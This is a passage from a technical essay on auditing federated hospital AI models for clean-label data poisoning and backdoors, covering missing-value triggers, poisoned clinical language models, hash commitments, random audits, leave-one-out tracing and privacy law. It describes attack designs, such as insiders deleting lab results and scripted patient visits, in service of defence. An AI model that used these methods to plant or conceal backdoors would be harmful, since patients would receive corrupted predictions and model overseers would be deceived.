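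Correct labels therefore hampered the attacker much less here than in the photograph experiments of Zeng and colleagues. If the same ratios held for the missing-value attack, it would need to poison about 0.8 to 1.3 per cent of the training data instead of 0.4 per cent. This is a rough guess, because a model learns a value outside the normal range more easily than a pattern of missing values. Pleiter and colleagues also trained each model on a single non-medical dataset, without averaging across sites.

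*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoned tabular data in a federation of vehicles that jointly train a model to classify safety messages from other vehicles as benign or malicious. The attacker altered a tenth of the benign messages at each compromised vehicle, replacing some values with extremes typical of malicious messages but keeping the "benign" label. The shared model then classified more malicious messages with those values as benign, while its accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed.

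This is good evidence that poisoned tables can affect a shared model without any label changes. It is weaker evidence about a single hospital, because the attack became much more successful as more vehicles took part. The attack also differs from an ordinary backdoor. Sagduyu and colleagues say it has no learned trigger, although they measured its success by making the same replacements in malicious test messages, which is much like testing a backdoor by inserting its trigger.

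Their defence scores each benign-labelled message for signs of tampering, based on whether it resembles malicious messages, whether its nearest neighbours are malicious, whether the model assigns its label a low probability, and whether near-identical copies exist. It then relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious and may delete others. This kept the attack's success low, but a hospital shouldn't copy the relabelling, because it would change correct "no complication" labels to "complication". Most of the checks also depend on a conflict between the record and its label, which a clean-label backdoor need not create. The search for near-identical copies is more promising. Ordinary intensive-care patients would rarely have the same pattern of gaps across all 816 cells, so 40 records with identical gaps would be worth inspecting. An attacker could vary the pattern, so finding no copies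 is only weak evidence that the records are clean.

### Rebuilding the training table

The laboratory's computer sends each blood result to the patient's health record. A program later selects the patients, converts the codes and fills in the columns of the training table. The auditor should run that program again on the original records and compare the new table with the one used in training, cell by cell. If the insider removed results only from the training table, the comparison will expose all 100 altered records.

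Some differences will be innocent because staff correct records all the time, so the auditor should work from a copy of the records made on the same day as the training table. The auditor also needs the hospital's own version of the program that builds the table. In *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, Manjah, Remacle and colleagues describe a system for predicting readmissions in which each hospital keeps its own way of preparing the columns. Someone should read the program as well as run it, since a line that drops certain results would produce the same altered table every time, and comparing the tables would not reveal the change.

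If the insider deleted results from the health record, other systems may still have traces of them. A lactate test leaves an order, a sample label, an entry in the laboratory's computer and often a bill. Suppose the auditor finds that 130 health records are missing a lactate result that the laboratory produced. A faulty connection between the laboratory's computer and the health record should affect all patients alike, so about 26 of the 130 should have had complications. If only six did, the fault doesn't explain which results are missing.

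The edit log, which lists who changed a record and when, can help explain the rest. Late changes are common because clerks add diagnosis codes after patients go home and laboratories correct results. The auditor should compare late changes for patients with and without complications, and look for any account that edited many records of patients with the same outcome.

None of these comparisons can expose a pattern that arose because a doctor really didn't order the test.

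### What standard quality checks cover

Many hospitals already run automatic checks on their records. Those that use the OMOP common data model, a standard layout and vocabulary for health records, can run the Data Quality Dashboard from OHDSI, an international research network. *Increasing trust in real-world evidence through evaluation of observational data quality* groups the dashboard's checks into conformance to the standard, completeness and plausibility. Version 1 has 20 types of check, which OHDSI applies to different tables, columns and medical concepts to produce more than 3,351 individual checks.

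The table shows what some of these checks would find if an insider deleted two blood results from each of 100 records.

| What the check counts | Effect of the deleted results |
|---|---|
| Values that are biologically implausible | None, because the remaining values are genuine |
| Empty values in stored entries | None if the insider deleted the whole entry, a slight rise if only the value |
| Patients with no entry at all in a table | None, because the patients have other blood results |
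| Events before birth or more than 60 days after death | None |
| Diagnoses that don't fit the patient's sex | None |

The thresholds are also too loose for this purpose. For most tables, the check for patients without any entry fails by default only when 95 or 100 per cent of patients have none. This default is reasonable because many patients never need a given kind of care. OHDSI's *DQD Intro 2024* (2024) explains that the right threshold for a check that describes the data depends on what the hospital expects of its source and on the intended analysis.

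A dataset can score well on these checks and still have many gaps. *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data from staging to the OMOP common data model* reports that its studies passed 98 per cent of all checks and 100 per cent of the completeness checks, but the completeness checks accept empty values wherever the data model allows them.

The dashboard is designed to find errors and has no check that compares a feature with the outcome the model will learn to predict, so a hospital could pass every check with the backdoor's training records in place. A companion tool, ACHILLES, is somewhat more useful. According to OHDSI's *Chapter 15 Data Quality*, it computes more than 170 summaries, such as the distribution of age at death by gender. Hospitals could compare these summaries to find unusual columns, but would have to add their own counts for combinations of features and for the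 outcome.

### Counting patterns against the outcome

For each pattern of missing results and each combination of codes, the auditor counts how many patients have it and how many of them had the outcome. Other hospitals do the same and send their counts. In the example, the insider removed the lactate and albumin results of 100 patients without complications. Another 50 patients at the hospital lacked both results for ordinary reasons, and five of them had complications.

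| | Audited hospital | Nine other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Records without either result | 150 (1.5%) | 450 (0.5%) |
| Complications among them | 5 (3.3%) | 45 (10%) |

Patients without the two results do better than average at every hospital, presumably because doctors skip these tests when a patient looks well. At the nine other hospitals, 45 of these patients had complications, compared with the 90 expected from the overall rate of 20 per cent. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, yet nobody tampered with those records. A strong link with the outcome is therefore not, on its own, good evidence of an attack.

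Comparing the hospitals is more informative. If the true complication rate among patients with the pattern were 10 per cent at the audited hospital, it would have five or fewer complications among 150 such patients only about 0.2 per cent of the time. The pattern is also three times as common there as elsewhere. Chance can't explain that difference either, but a change in which tests doctors order might. The auditor should check whether the pattern became more common in one department or month, and whether it also became more common among patients with complications.

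### The problem of 124,750 pairs

The comparison was simple because the auditor already knew which two results to look at. A table with 500 yes/no features, such as "has a lactate result" or "has diabetes", contains

$$\frac{500 \times 499}{2} = 124{,}750$$

pairs. To screen them, the auditor can calculate a p-value for each pair, which is the chance of finding a link with the outcome at least as strong as the observed one if no link existed. If the auditor flags every pair with a p-value below 0.001, about 125 pairs will be false alarms even if none has any real connection with complications. Real but innocent links, such as the one between skipped tests and good health, will make the list longer.

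A stricter threshold removes most of the chance findings. Dividing 0.05 by 124,750 gives a threshold of about 0.0000004, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 per cent. The cost is that a trigger must then appear in more records before the auditor can notice it. If a share *s* of all patients had no complication, the chance that *k* unrelated patients all had none is

$$s^k$$

The table shows how many records with the trigger the hospital would need, all without complications, for this chance to fall below each threshold.

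| Patients without complications | Records needed at 0.001 | Records needed at 0.0000004 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 22 |
| 80% | 31 | 67 |
| 95% | 135 | 288 |

The missing-value study altered 0.4 per cent of its data, which would be 40 records at the example hospital. With 80 per cent of patients free of complications, the looser threshold would flag a pair of features found only in those 40 records, as one of more than 125 alarms, but the stricter threshold would not. Triggers are hardest to find when complications are rare, because a group of patients without any is then not unusual.

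Researchers often deal with false alarms by repeating a test on other data, but this would not separate a planted trigger from chance findings. If the auditor retested the 125 chance findings at another hospital with the same threshold of 0.001, probably none would pass, but a trigger would fail too because the insider altered only one hospital's records. Replication can identify natural links that hold everywhere, but a pair that fails to replicate could be a coincidence, a local habit or a trigger.

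The auditor could try to rule out coincidence by splitting the hospital's own records at random and testing each half, but a trigger in 40 records would appear only about 20 times in each half, too few to reach even the looser threshold. Other hospitals may also have too few cases to show that a link is absent. If one has four patients with the suspicious pair, all four would avoid complications by chance 41 per cent of the time.

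Some of the image screens can also help shorten the list. Pleiter and colleagues found that spectral signatures separated altered records from clean ones in most of their tests, though an attacker who knew about the screen could usually evade it.

### Inserting a pattern into records

The shared model can help sort the remaining candidates, because a coincidence the model never learned won't change its answers. An honest hospital copies the records of patients who had complications, deletes the lactate and albumin results from the copies, and runs the model again. For comparison, it deletes two other results from a second set of copies.

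The test is harder to interpret than with X-rays, because missing results may also change the estimate of a model without a backdoor. Suppose the model's average estimate for these patients is a 60 per cent risk, and patients without the two results had half the usual complication rate at the nine other hospitals. A model without a backdoor would probably not lower its estimate below 30 per cent, because the rest of the record already reflects some of the doctor's reasons for skipping the tests. If the estimate falls to 5 per cent, the model relies on the absence of the results far more than ordinary care can justify.

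The hospital should test the model on many kinds of patients. Joe and colleagues could make an attack aimed at patients over 80 kilograms affect them more than lighter patients, so a test on lighter patients alone might have missed most of the effect. The hospital should also discard impossible combinations, such as a pregnancy code in a man's record, because the model's output for them means little.

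A computer can change health records without any image editing, so the hospital could test every pair of features instead of only the suspicious ones. Testing all 124,750 pairs on 300 records each would require about 37 million predictions, which a small model could make in a reasonable time. Combinations of three features would require more than six billion. The 816 cells of the intensive-care mask have 2^816 possible patterns, far too many to test, so for longer patterns the auditor has to rely on candidates from the training data.

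### Phrases in clinical notes

Doctors' notes are harder to search for triggers than columns of structured data because almost any phrase could be one. Kirci and Gursoy observe that, for text in general, checking the labels doesn't expose a clean-label attack.

The auditor can count how often each phrase occurs with each outcome, but if a hospital's notes contain 200,000 different phrases, a significance threshold of 0.001 will produce about 200 false alarms. Doctors reuse their own stock sentences, so a phrase may reveal who wrote the note. If that doctor mostly treats healthy patients, the phrase will predict a good outcome even if nobody planted it. The auditor should therefore compare notes by the same author with each other.

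Research on poisoned medical text hasn't yet established how well such an attack would work with correct labels. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) adapted BioGPT, a medical language model, to breast cancer using 65,000 de-identified clinical notes. They then trained it on answers that contained an inserted term. In one example, the answer recommended mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some chemotherapy, instead of Tylenol for pain. The poisoned models used the inserted terms much more often than the clean models did, and their answers scored about as well for fluency.

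Das and colleagues call this attack "clean-label", by which they mean that the poisoned text is meaningful and grammatical. But an answer that recommends the wrong drug is an incorrect label, and an oncologist who read it would object. The words they call triggers appear in the model's answer, whereas a backdoor's trigger would be in the question or the patient's note. Their study shows that fluent text can hide poisoning from automatic quality scores, but not that a backdoor can survive a medical review.

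In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) study language models that several organisations train together. The organisations are all honest, but some of the data they collect comes from attackers. Ten sites each applied an existing screen to their own data, a tenth of which was poisoned. The screen found only 47 to 79 per cent of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor still worked 22 to 92 per cent of the time. Some sites had too few examples to separate the poisoned ones from the rest.

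ProtegoFed therefore lets sites combine what they find. Each site calculates how every example would change the model, groups examples with similar effects, and sends the server only the average of its main group. The server compares these averages to help the sites decide which groups are poisoned. The method found 92 to 100 per cent of the poisoned examples and cut the attack success rate almost to zero.

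Hospitals could share group averages without sharing notes. But the attackers in this study could change both the question and the answer, so the results don't depend on the labels being correct. The method works because a model learns to give one fixed answer to every triggered question faster than it learns the variety of normal answers. If thousands of ordinary notes already have the label "no complication", a hundred altered notes with the same label would stand out less. A dishonest hospital could also send a false average.

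### Real visits with scripted symptoms

Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which every record would be genuine. Over 12 to 18 months, 200 to 500 recruited people book appointments across a health system and describe scripted symptoms. Medical scribe software turns each consultation into a written note. The health system later trains its models on these notes, which make up less than 0.1 per cent of its data.

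Rebuilding the training table would not reveal the attack, because the notes match the consultations, the edit logs are in order and the doctors remember the visits. The labels could also be correct, since "no heart disease" is the right diagnosis for a healthy person who complains of chest pain and has normal test results. Only the patient's account of their symptoms is false, and no hospital system can verify that. Even 500 visits in 18 months would average about one a day across the whole health system, so a single doctor would be unlikely to notice a pattern.

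Abtahi and colleagues have low confidence in this scenario and know of no precedent. It would require hundreds of people to keep a secret, and it depends on a few hundred cases being enough regardless of the dataset's size, which is uncertain. To detect it, they suggest looking for clusters of visits over time and for notes with unusually similar language, but they haven't tested either method. Similar language would be a weak sign, since a scribe may write many patients' notes in the same style. Comparing patients' visits also raises legal problems.

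The auditor could still look for a phrase that predicts "no heart disease" in this health system but not in others. An honest hospital could then add the phrase to the notes of patients who have heart disease. If the model stopped recognising the disease, the federation would have good reason to repair it, even if nobody could prove that the original patients had lied.

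## Verifying a hospital's audit and tracing a backdoor to its source

An audit of images or records takes place inside the hospital, and the other sites see only the report. A hospital that planted a backdoor may therefore be auditing itself, and it can report that its data are clean without checking them.

An honest hospital's audit can also be worthless if the person who runs it is the attacker. Abtahi and colleagues consider an insider with routine access, such as a radiology technician, data analyst or research coordinator, the most feasible attacker. A hospital might well choose a data analyst to audit its training data.

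### Dishonest insiders and dishonest hospitals

If the hospital is honest, separating duties solves much of the problem. The auditor should never have had write access to the image archive or the training set, and should work from logs and backups that the insider couldn't reach. A dishonest hospital controls the auditor, the logs and the backups, so the other sites need checks that don't rely on what it reports.

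| Check | Dishonest insider at an honest hospital | Dishonest hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing training files with the originals | Works if the insider can't alter the originals | Fails, because the hospital can alter both or invent the result |
| Reviewing access logs | Works if the insider can't edit every copy | Fails unless someone outside holds a copy |
| Comparing counts with other hospitals | Works | Works only if the hospital can't falsify its counts |
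| Trigger-insertion test at another hospital | Works for a known trigger | Works for a known trigger |
| Retraining without the suspect hospital | Works for a known trigger | Works for a known trigger |

The last two checks need nothing from the suspect hospital. However, most candidate triggers come from checks run inside it, so a federation has good reason to make those internal checks harder to fake.

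### Committing to a training set

Before training starts, the hospital can calculate a hash for each training case, including its label. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it sends to the other sites. If anyone later changes a single film, the final hash won't match. To prove that a film belonged to a set of 20,000, the hospital shows only that film and about 15 intermediate hashes, so the other films stay private.

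A hash can give away a short health record, because an outsider could hash every plausible combination of age, sex and diagnosis until one matched. The hospital should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveal that number only to an auditor who asks for the record.

US privacy rules may restrict these hashes too. The federal regulation *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR) allows a hospital to label de-identified records with a code only if the code is not derived from information about the patient, but a hash of the record is derived from that information. The hospital can mostly avoid this problem by sharing only the final hash, which covers thousands of patients.

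The commitment proves only that the training set hasn't changed since the hospital sent the hash. The set could already have been poisoned by then, or the hospital could have trained on different data. If an insider marked 250 films in March and the hospital made its commitment in April, the hash would cover the marked films, and checking the set against it would not reveal them.

### Asking for randomly chosen cases

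Once the hospital has committed, the federation can pick cases at random and ask for the training copy and the archived original of each. The sites should draw the cases together. Each site sends the others a hash of a secret random number, then they all reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which cases the hospital must produce. No site can change its number after seeing the others, so one honest site is enough to make the draw random.

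In the earlier example of 250 marked films among 20,000, a sample of 240 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. A dishonest hospital might claim to have lost the original of any marked film in the sample. If 2 per cent of its originals really are missing, the sample will include about five genuine losses, and hiding three marked films would raise the total to about eight. Genuine losses alone would reach eight about one time in nine, so the total wouldn't prove that the hospital was hiding films. The auditor should follow up each missing film, perhaps through a copy at the referring doctor's practice or at another hospital.

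The draw should cover every examination that met the federation's criteria, so that the hospital can't create a trigger by leaving films out.

Even if the two copies match, a dishonest hospital could have altered both, unless the X-ray machine signed the original or someone outside the hospital holds a copy. Comparing against a signed original also won't reveal a mark that was already in the image when it was taken.

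### Sending in an outside auditor

An outside auditor can watch the hospital export files from its live archive, interview the technicians and trace an odd marking back to the clinic that uses it, none of which is possible with a list of hashes alone. The auditor should bring their own software and choose the cases on the day of the audit. The federation should pay the auditor, since one who depends on the hospital for future work has a reason to be lenient.

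A successful visit shows that an independent auditor saw the comparison take place, but not that the hospital gave the auditor access to every system. A hospital that prepared for the visit could present a cleaned copy of its archive. The commitment makes this harder because the files the auditor sees must match the hash the hospital sent before training.

### Hardware that attests to the training

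The commitment and the visit both leave open whether the hospital trained on the data it showed. Processors with a protected area, which a server can use to compare updates privately, can help here as well:

1. The sites agree on a training program and record its hash.
2. The hospital loads the program into the protected area of its own computer, and the processor calculates the hash of what it loaded.
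3. The program reads the training set and checks it against the hospital's commitment.
4. The program trains the model and attaches the hash of the data to the update.
5. The processor signs a statement that links the update to the program, and the server checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key.

If the hardware is sound, this proves that the agreed program produced the update from the committed data. A dishonest hospital could no longer enlarge its update or secretly train on a different dataset. But the insider assumed here does neither, so the program would train on the 250 marked films as agreed, and the processor's signature on the result would be valid.

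Attestation is more useful against this insider when the protected area also runs the audit. The program could count how often each marking occurs with each label and sign the counts, so the hospital could not report false ones. The hospital could still supply altered data to the program, so random requests for originals would still be needed.

### Comparing counts without sharing records

Hospitals can compare counts of features and outcomes without exchanging records, but small counts can still reveal a patient's medical information. If a hospital reports that one patient had two rare diagnoses and that this patient had a complication, anyone who can identify the patient learns about the complication.

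Organisations that publish health statistics often withhold counts below about ten for this reason. That rule removes the figures that matter most in a search for a rare trigger. Suppose a pattern of missing results appears in 40 records at the audited hospital, all without complications, and in four records at each of nine other hospitals. All nine would withhold their counts, and the auditor would have nothing to compare with the 40.

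Secure aggregation works on counts as well as on updates. The nine hospitals could reveal only their total, perhaps 36 patients with seven complications. That total is above the threshold and is all the auditor needs. The hospitals should fix the group in advance, because if they repeated the sum with only eight hospitals, anyone could subtract one total from the other and recover the ninth hospital's count.

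Another method, differential privacy, adds random noise to each count so that the result hardly depends on whether any one patient is in the data. The usual form of noise for a count has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon}$$

where *ε* is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. With a budget of 1, the noise is about 1.4 patients, which would do little harm to a count of 40. But the same patient can appear in many counts, so the hospital has to divide the budget among them. Ten counts would each have noise of about 14 patients. If the hospital counted all 124,750 pairs of features in the earlier example, the noise would exceed 176,000 patients per count. Better ways of tracking the budget reduce that figure a great deal, though not enough to leave a pattern in 40 records visible. Hospitals can therefore use noise only after other checks have reduced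 the list to a few candidates.

### Retraining without each hospital

After a positive trigger-insertion test, the federation can identify whose data caused the behaviour by retraining the model, leaving out one hospital at a time, and repeating the test each time. The table shows hypothetical results for 20 hospitals, using 60 films of diseased chests.

| Training run | Missed without the mark | Missed with the mark |
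|---|---|---|
| All 20 hospitals | 6 | 54 |
| Without hospital 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Without any one of the others | 5 to 7 | 52 to 55 |

Hospital 7's data are clearly necessary for the backdoor. The column for unmarked films matters because removing a hospital can also change the model's overall performance. Each run has to start from a version of the model that hospital 7 never influenced, because a backdoor can persist long after its source leaves.

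Real results would probably be less clear. Training involves chance, so the federation should also repeat the run that includes all the hospitals to see how much the results vary. If two hospitals contributed the same trigger, leaving out only one of them might change very little. Leaving out each possible pair in turn would take 190 runs.

Tracing can also reveal a hospital's update that secure aggregation was meant to hide. If two runs start from the same parameters, differ only in that one leaves out a hospital, and the other hospitals train exactly the same way in both, subtracting one first-round total from the other gives the missing hospital's update. Starting each run from different random parameters prevents this exact subtraction, but a federation that always starts from the same pretrained model can't do that.

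### Cheaper ways to trace it

Retraining 20 times, leaving out a different hospital each time, takes two months if each run takes three days and the hospitals can do only one at a time. They can save most of that time by leaving out half of the suspects at once. If the backdoor disappears, its source is in the omitted half. Otherwise, it is in the other half. Repeating this on the half that contains the source narrows 20 suspects to one in at most five runs. The method assumes a single source, so the federation should check the result with a final run that leaves out only the identified hospital.

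A server that kept every hospital's updates can avoid retraining. It starts from the original model and adds up the stored updates again, leaving out one hospital's. For a network with 25 million parameters, storing the updates of 20 hospitals over 100 rounds takes about 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The result is approximate, because the other hospitals calculated their later updates from a shared model that the omitted hospital had already influenced.

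The server can also run the trigger-insertion test on each hospital's returned model before averaging. In the toy model without erosion, the attacker's copy has a trigger strength of 51 per cent in the second round, while the honest copies stay at 2.5 per cent. By round 100, the attacker's copy is at about 96 per cent and the honest copies are at 92 per cent, so the federation should test models saved from early rounds.

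A rougher estimate combines all the rounds. Let *S* measure how much the mark raises the model's score for "normal" on films of diseased chests. The contribution of hospital *k* is then approximately

$$C_k \approx \sum_t \frac{n_k}{N}\,\nabla S(w_t)\cdot u_t^k$$

Here *uᵏ* is the hospital's update in round *t*, and *n_k*/*N* is its weight. The gradient ∇*S* gives how quickly *S* changes with each parameter of the shared model *w_t*. A large positive total means the hospital's updates repeatedly strengthened the response to the mark. The formula is accurate only for small updates, and a hospital that makes 2,000 adjustments before reporting back may send a large one. The federation should use the formula to decide which hospital to leave out first.

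All of these shortcuts except leaving out half of the suspects require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

Abtahi and colleagues suggest another approach, which they say nobody has validated, in which data stewards watch for hospitals whose local models often disagree with the rest. A children's hospital's model would also disagree often, so the method might cast suspicion on the wrong site. They are right that federated learning makes it hard to identify a backdoor's source, but much of the difficulty goes away once someone knows the trigger.

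### What a changed result proves

If the backdoor disappears when the federation retrains the model without hospital 7, something in hospital 7's data produced it. This test can't distinguish between an insider, an intruder who broke into the archive, and an innocent habit like the clinic's use of metal arrows.

The federation can suspend the hospital's contributions on this evidence, since that protects patients whatever the cause. It shouldn't accuse anyone until the hospital's records and logs support the accusation. If it treated every positive trace as an attack, honest hospitals would have a reason to refuse audits.

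### Do privacy laws hinder detection?

In their 2025 preprint, Abtahi and colleagues wrote that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "paradoxically might shield attackers from detection". In the published article, they more cautiously call the problems "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", a description that fits the legal texts better.

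HIPAA gives a hospital considerable room to audit its own data. eCFR's *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations* lets a hospital use patient information for its own operations without asking for patients' consent, and eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* counts quality assessment, patient safety activities and auditing among those operations. Abtahi and colleagues mention ethics board approval and de-identification as conditions, but these mainly concern research. A quality study does not count as an operation if its main purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge, so a hospital that audited its data chiefly to publish the results would have to follow the research rules.

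The article also reports that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they worry about breaking the rules. This could be a serious obstacle in practice, though it comes more from how hospitals interpret the law than from the law itself.

Under HIPAA, a hospital may give another hospital identifiable information for the recipient's operations only if both have or had a relationship with the patient and the information concerns that relationship. Most patients will have attended only one hospital in the federation, so hospitals generally can't swap records to check each other's work. An exception covers hospitals in an "organized health care arrangement", but a federation may not meet the legal definition.

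An outside auditor has more freedom, because a contractor that handles patient information for several hospitals may combine their data for analyses related to the hospitals' operations if each hospital's contract permits it. The contractor generally can't pass one hospital's records to another, but it can report that a marking predicts health at only one hospital.

Hospitals can also share a "limited data set", without names and other direct identifiers, for research, public health or operations if the recipient signs a data use agreement. This would suit an audit better than full de-identification by the standard checklist, which removes every part of a date except the year. A limited data set can include full dates, which would let an auditor find the month in which a marking first appeared. Neither version may contain device serial numbers, so the hospital would have to replace an X-ray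 machine's serial number with a label such as "machine A".

### Duties that help the defender

Parts of these laws require the kind of security that an audit depends on. eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, known as the Security Rule, requires hospitals to regularly review audit logs, keep retrievable exact copies of patient information, and protect it from improper alteration. Hospitals must also consider using an electronic method to confirm that nobody has altered the information without authority. If they decide that such a method isn't reasonable, they must document why and adopt an equivalent measure where one is reasonable.

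The Security Rule covers only identifiable patient information, so it stops applying to a hospital's training copies once they are de-identified, even though an insider could easily add the trigger to them. The original archive remains protected. A federation should therefore write its own rules for the training copies into its contracts.

In December 2024, HHS proposed the first update to the HIPAA Security Rule since 2013 (*HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), the department has moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it as a long-term action. Hospitals planning an audit now have to work with the existing rule.

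The GDPR is harder to apply. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* summarises the general ban on processing health data and its exceptions, which include explicit consent, health care, public health and research. Abtahi and colleagues say that automated pattern analysis with legal or significant effects requires explicit consent, but consent is only one of the exceptions. Article 22, which they also cite, concerns decisions about people that a computer makes alone, and a program that picks out films for a radiologist to reread makes no such decision about the patients.

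Recital 49 offers some support for security monitoring. It recognises a legitimate interest in processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate to protect networks and systems, including against malicious actions that compromise the integrity of stored data (reproduced in VeraSafe's *Recital 49 Network and information security as overriding legitimate interest*). A poisoned training set fits this general wording better than it fits the recital's examples, quoted by activeMind.legal, which are unauthorised access, malicious code and denial-of-service attacks. A recital only helps to interpret the law, and a legitimate interest doesn't lift the ban on processing health data, so the hospital still needs one of the exceptions in Article 9. Public hospitals may also need a different legal basis, because public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks.

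GDPR.eu's *Art. 32 GDPR Security of processing* also requires organisations to take security measures appropriate to the risk, including measures that maintain the integrity of their systems. This gives a hospital a good argument for checking its training data, but the article doesn't prescribe how.

### What AI and device regulators require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning attacks on training data and pretrained components. This duty falls on the system's provider, which in a federation may be a company or a consortium, and not on every hospital that contributes data. The Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which normally include medical devices.

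Abtahi and colleagues say that the AI Act has no specific requirement for adversarial testing of medical devices. This is true in the sense that Article 15 prescribes no particular test. A provider could satisfy the article with many measures, and it doesn't mention trigger-insertion tests or commitments to a training set.

The article similarly criticizes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for guidance that focuses more on declining performance than on deliberate attacks. However, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices does list data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats that manufacturers should consider. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, even in its final form. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers backdoors and clean-label poisoning in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which is also voluntary.

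Abtahi and colleagues note that the European Commission must adopt measures to put the European Health Data Space into operation by March 2027, and they want these measures to require robust aggregation. That would help against some attacks, but probably less against clean-label ones. A requirement to commit to training data and keep old versions of the model would add little burden, and it would help investigators even if an attack had passed every filter.
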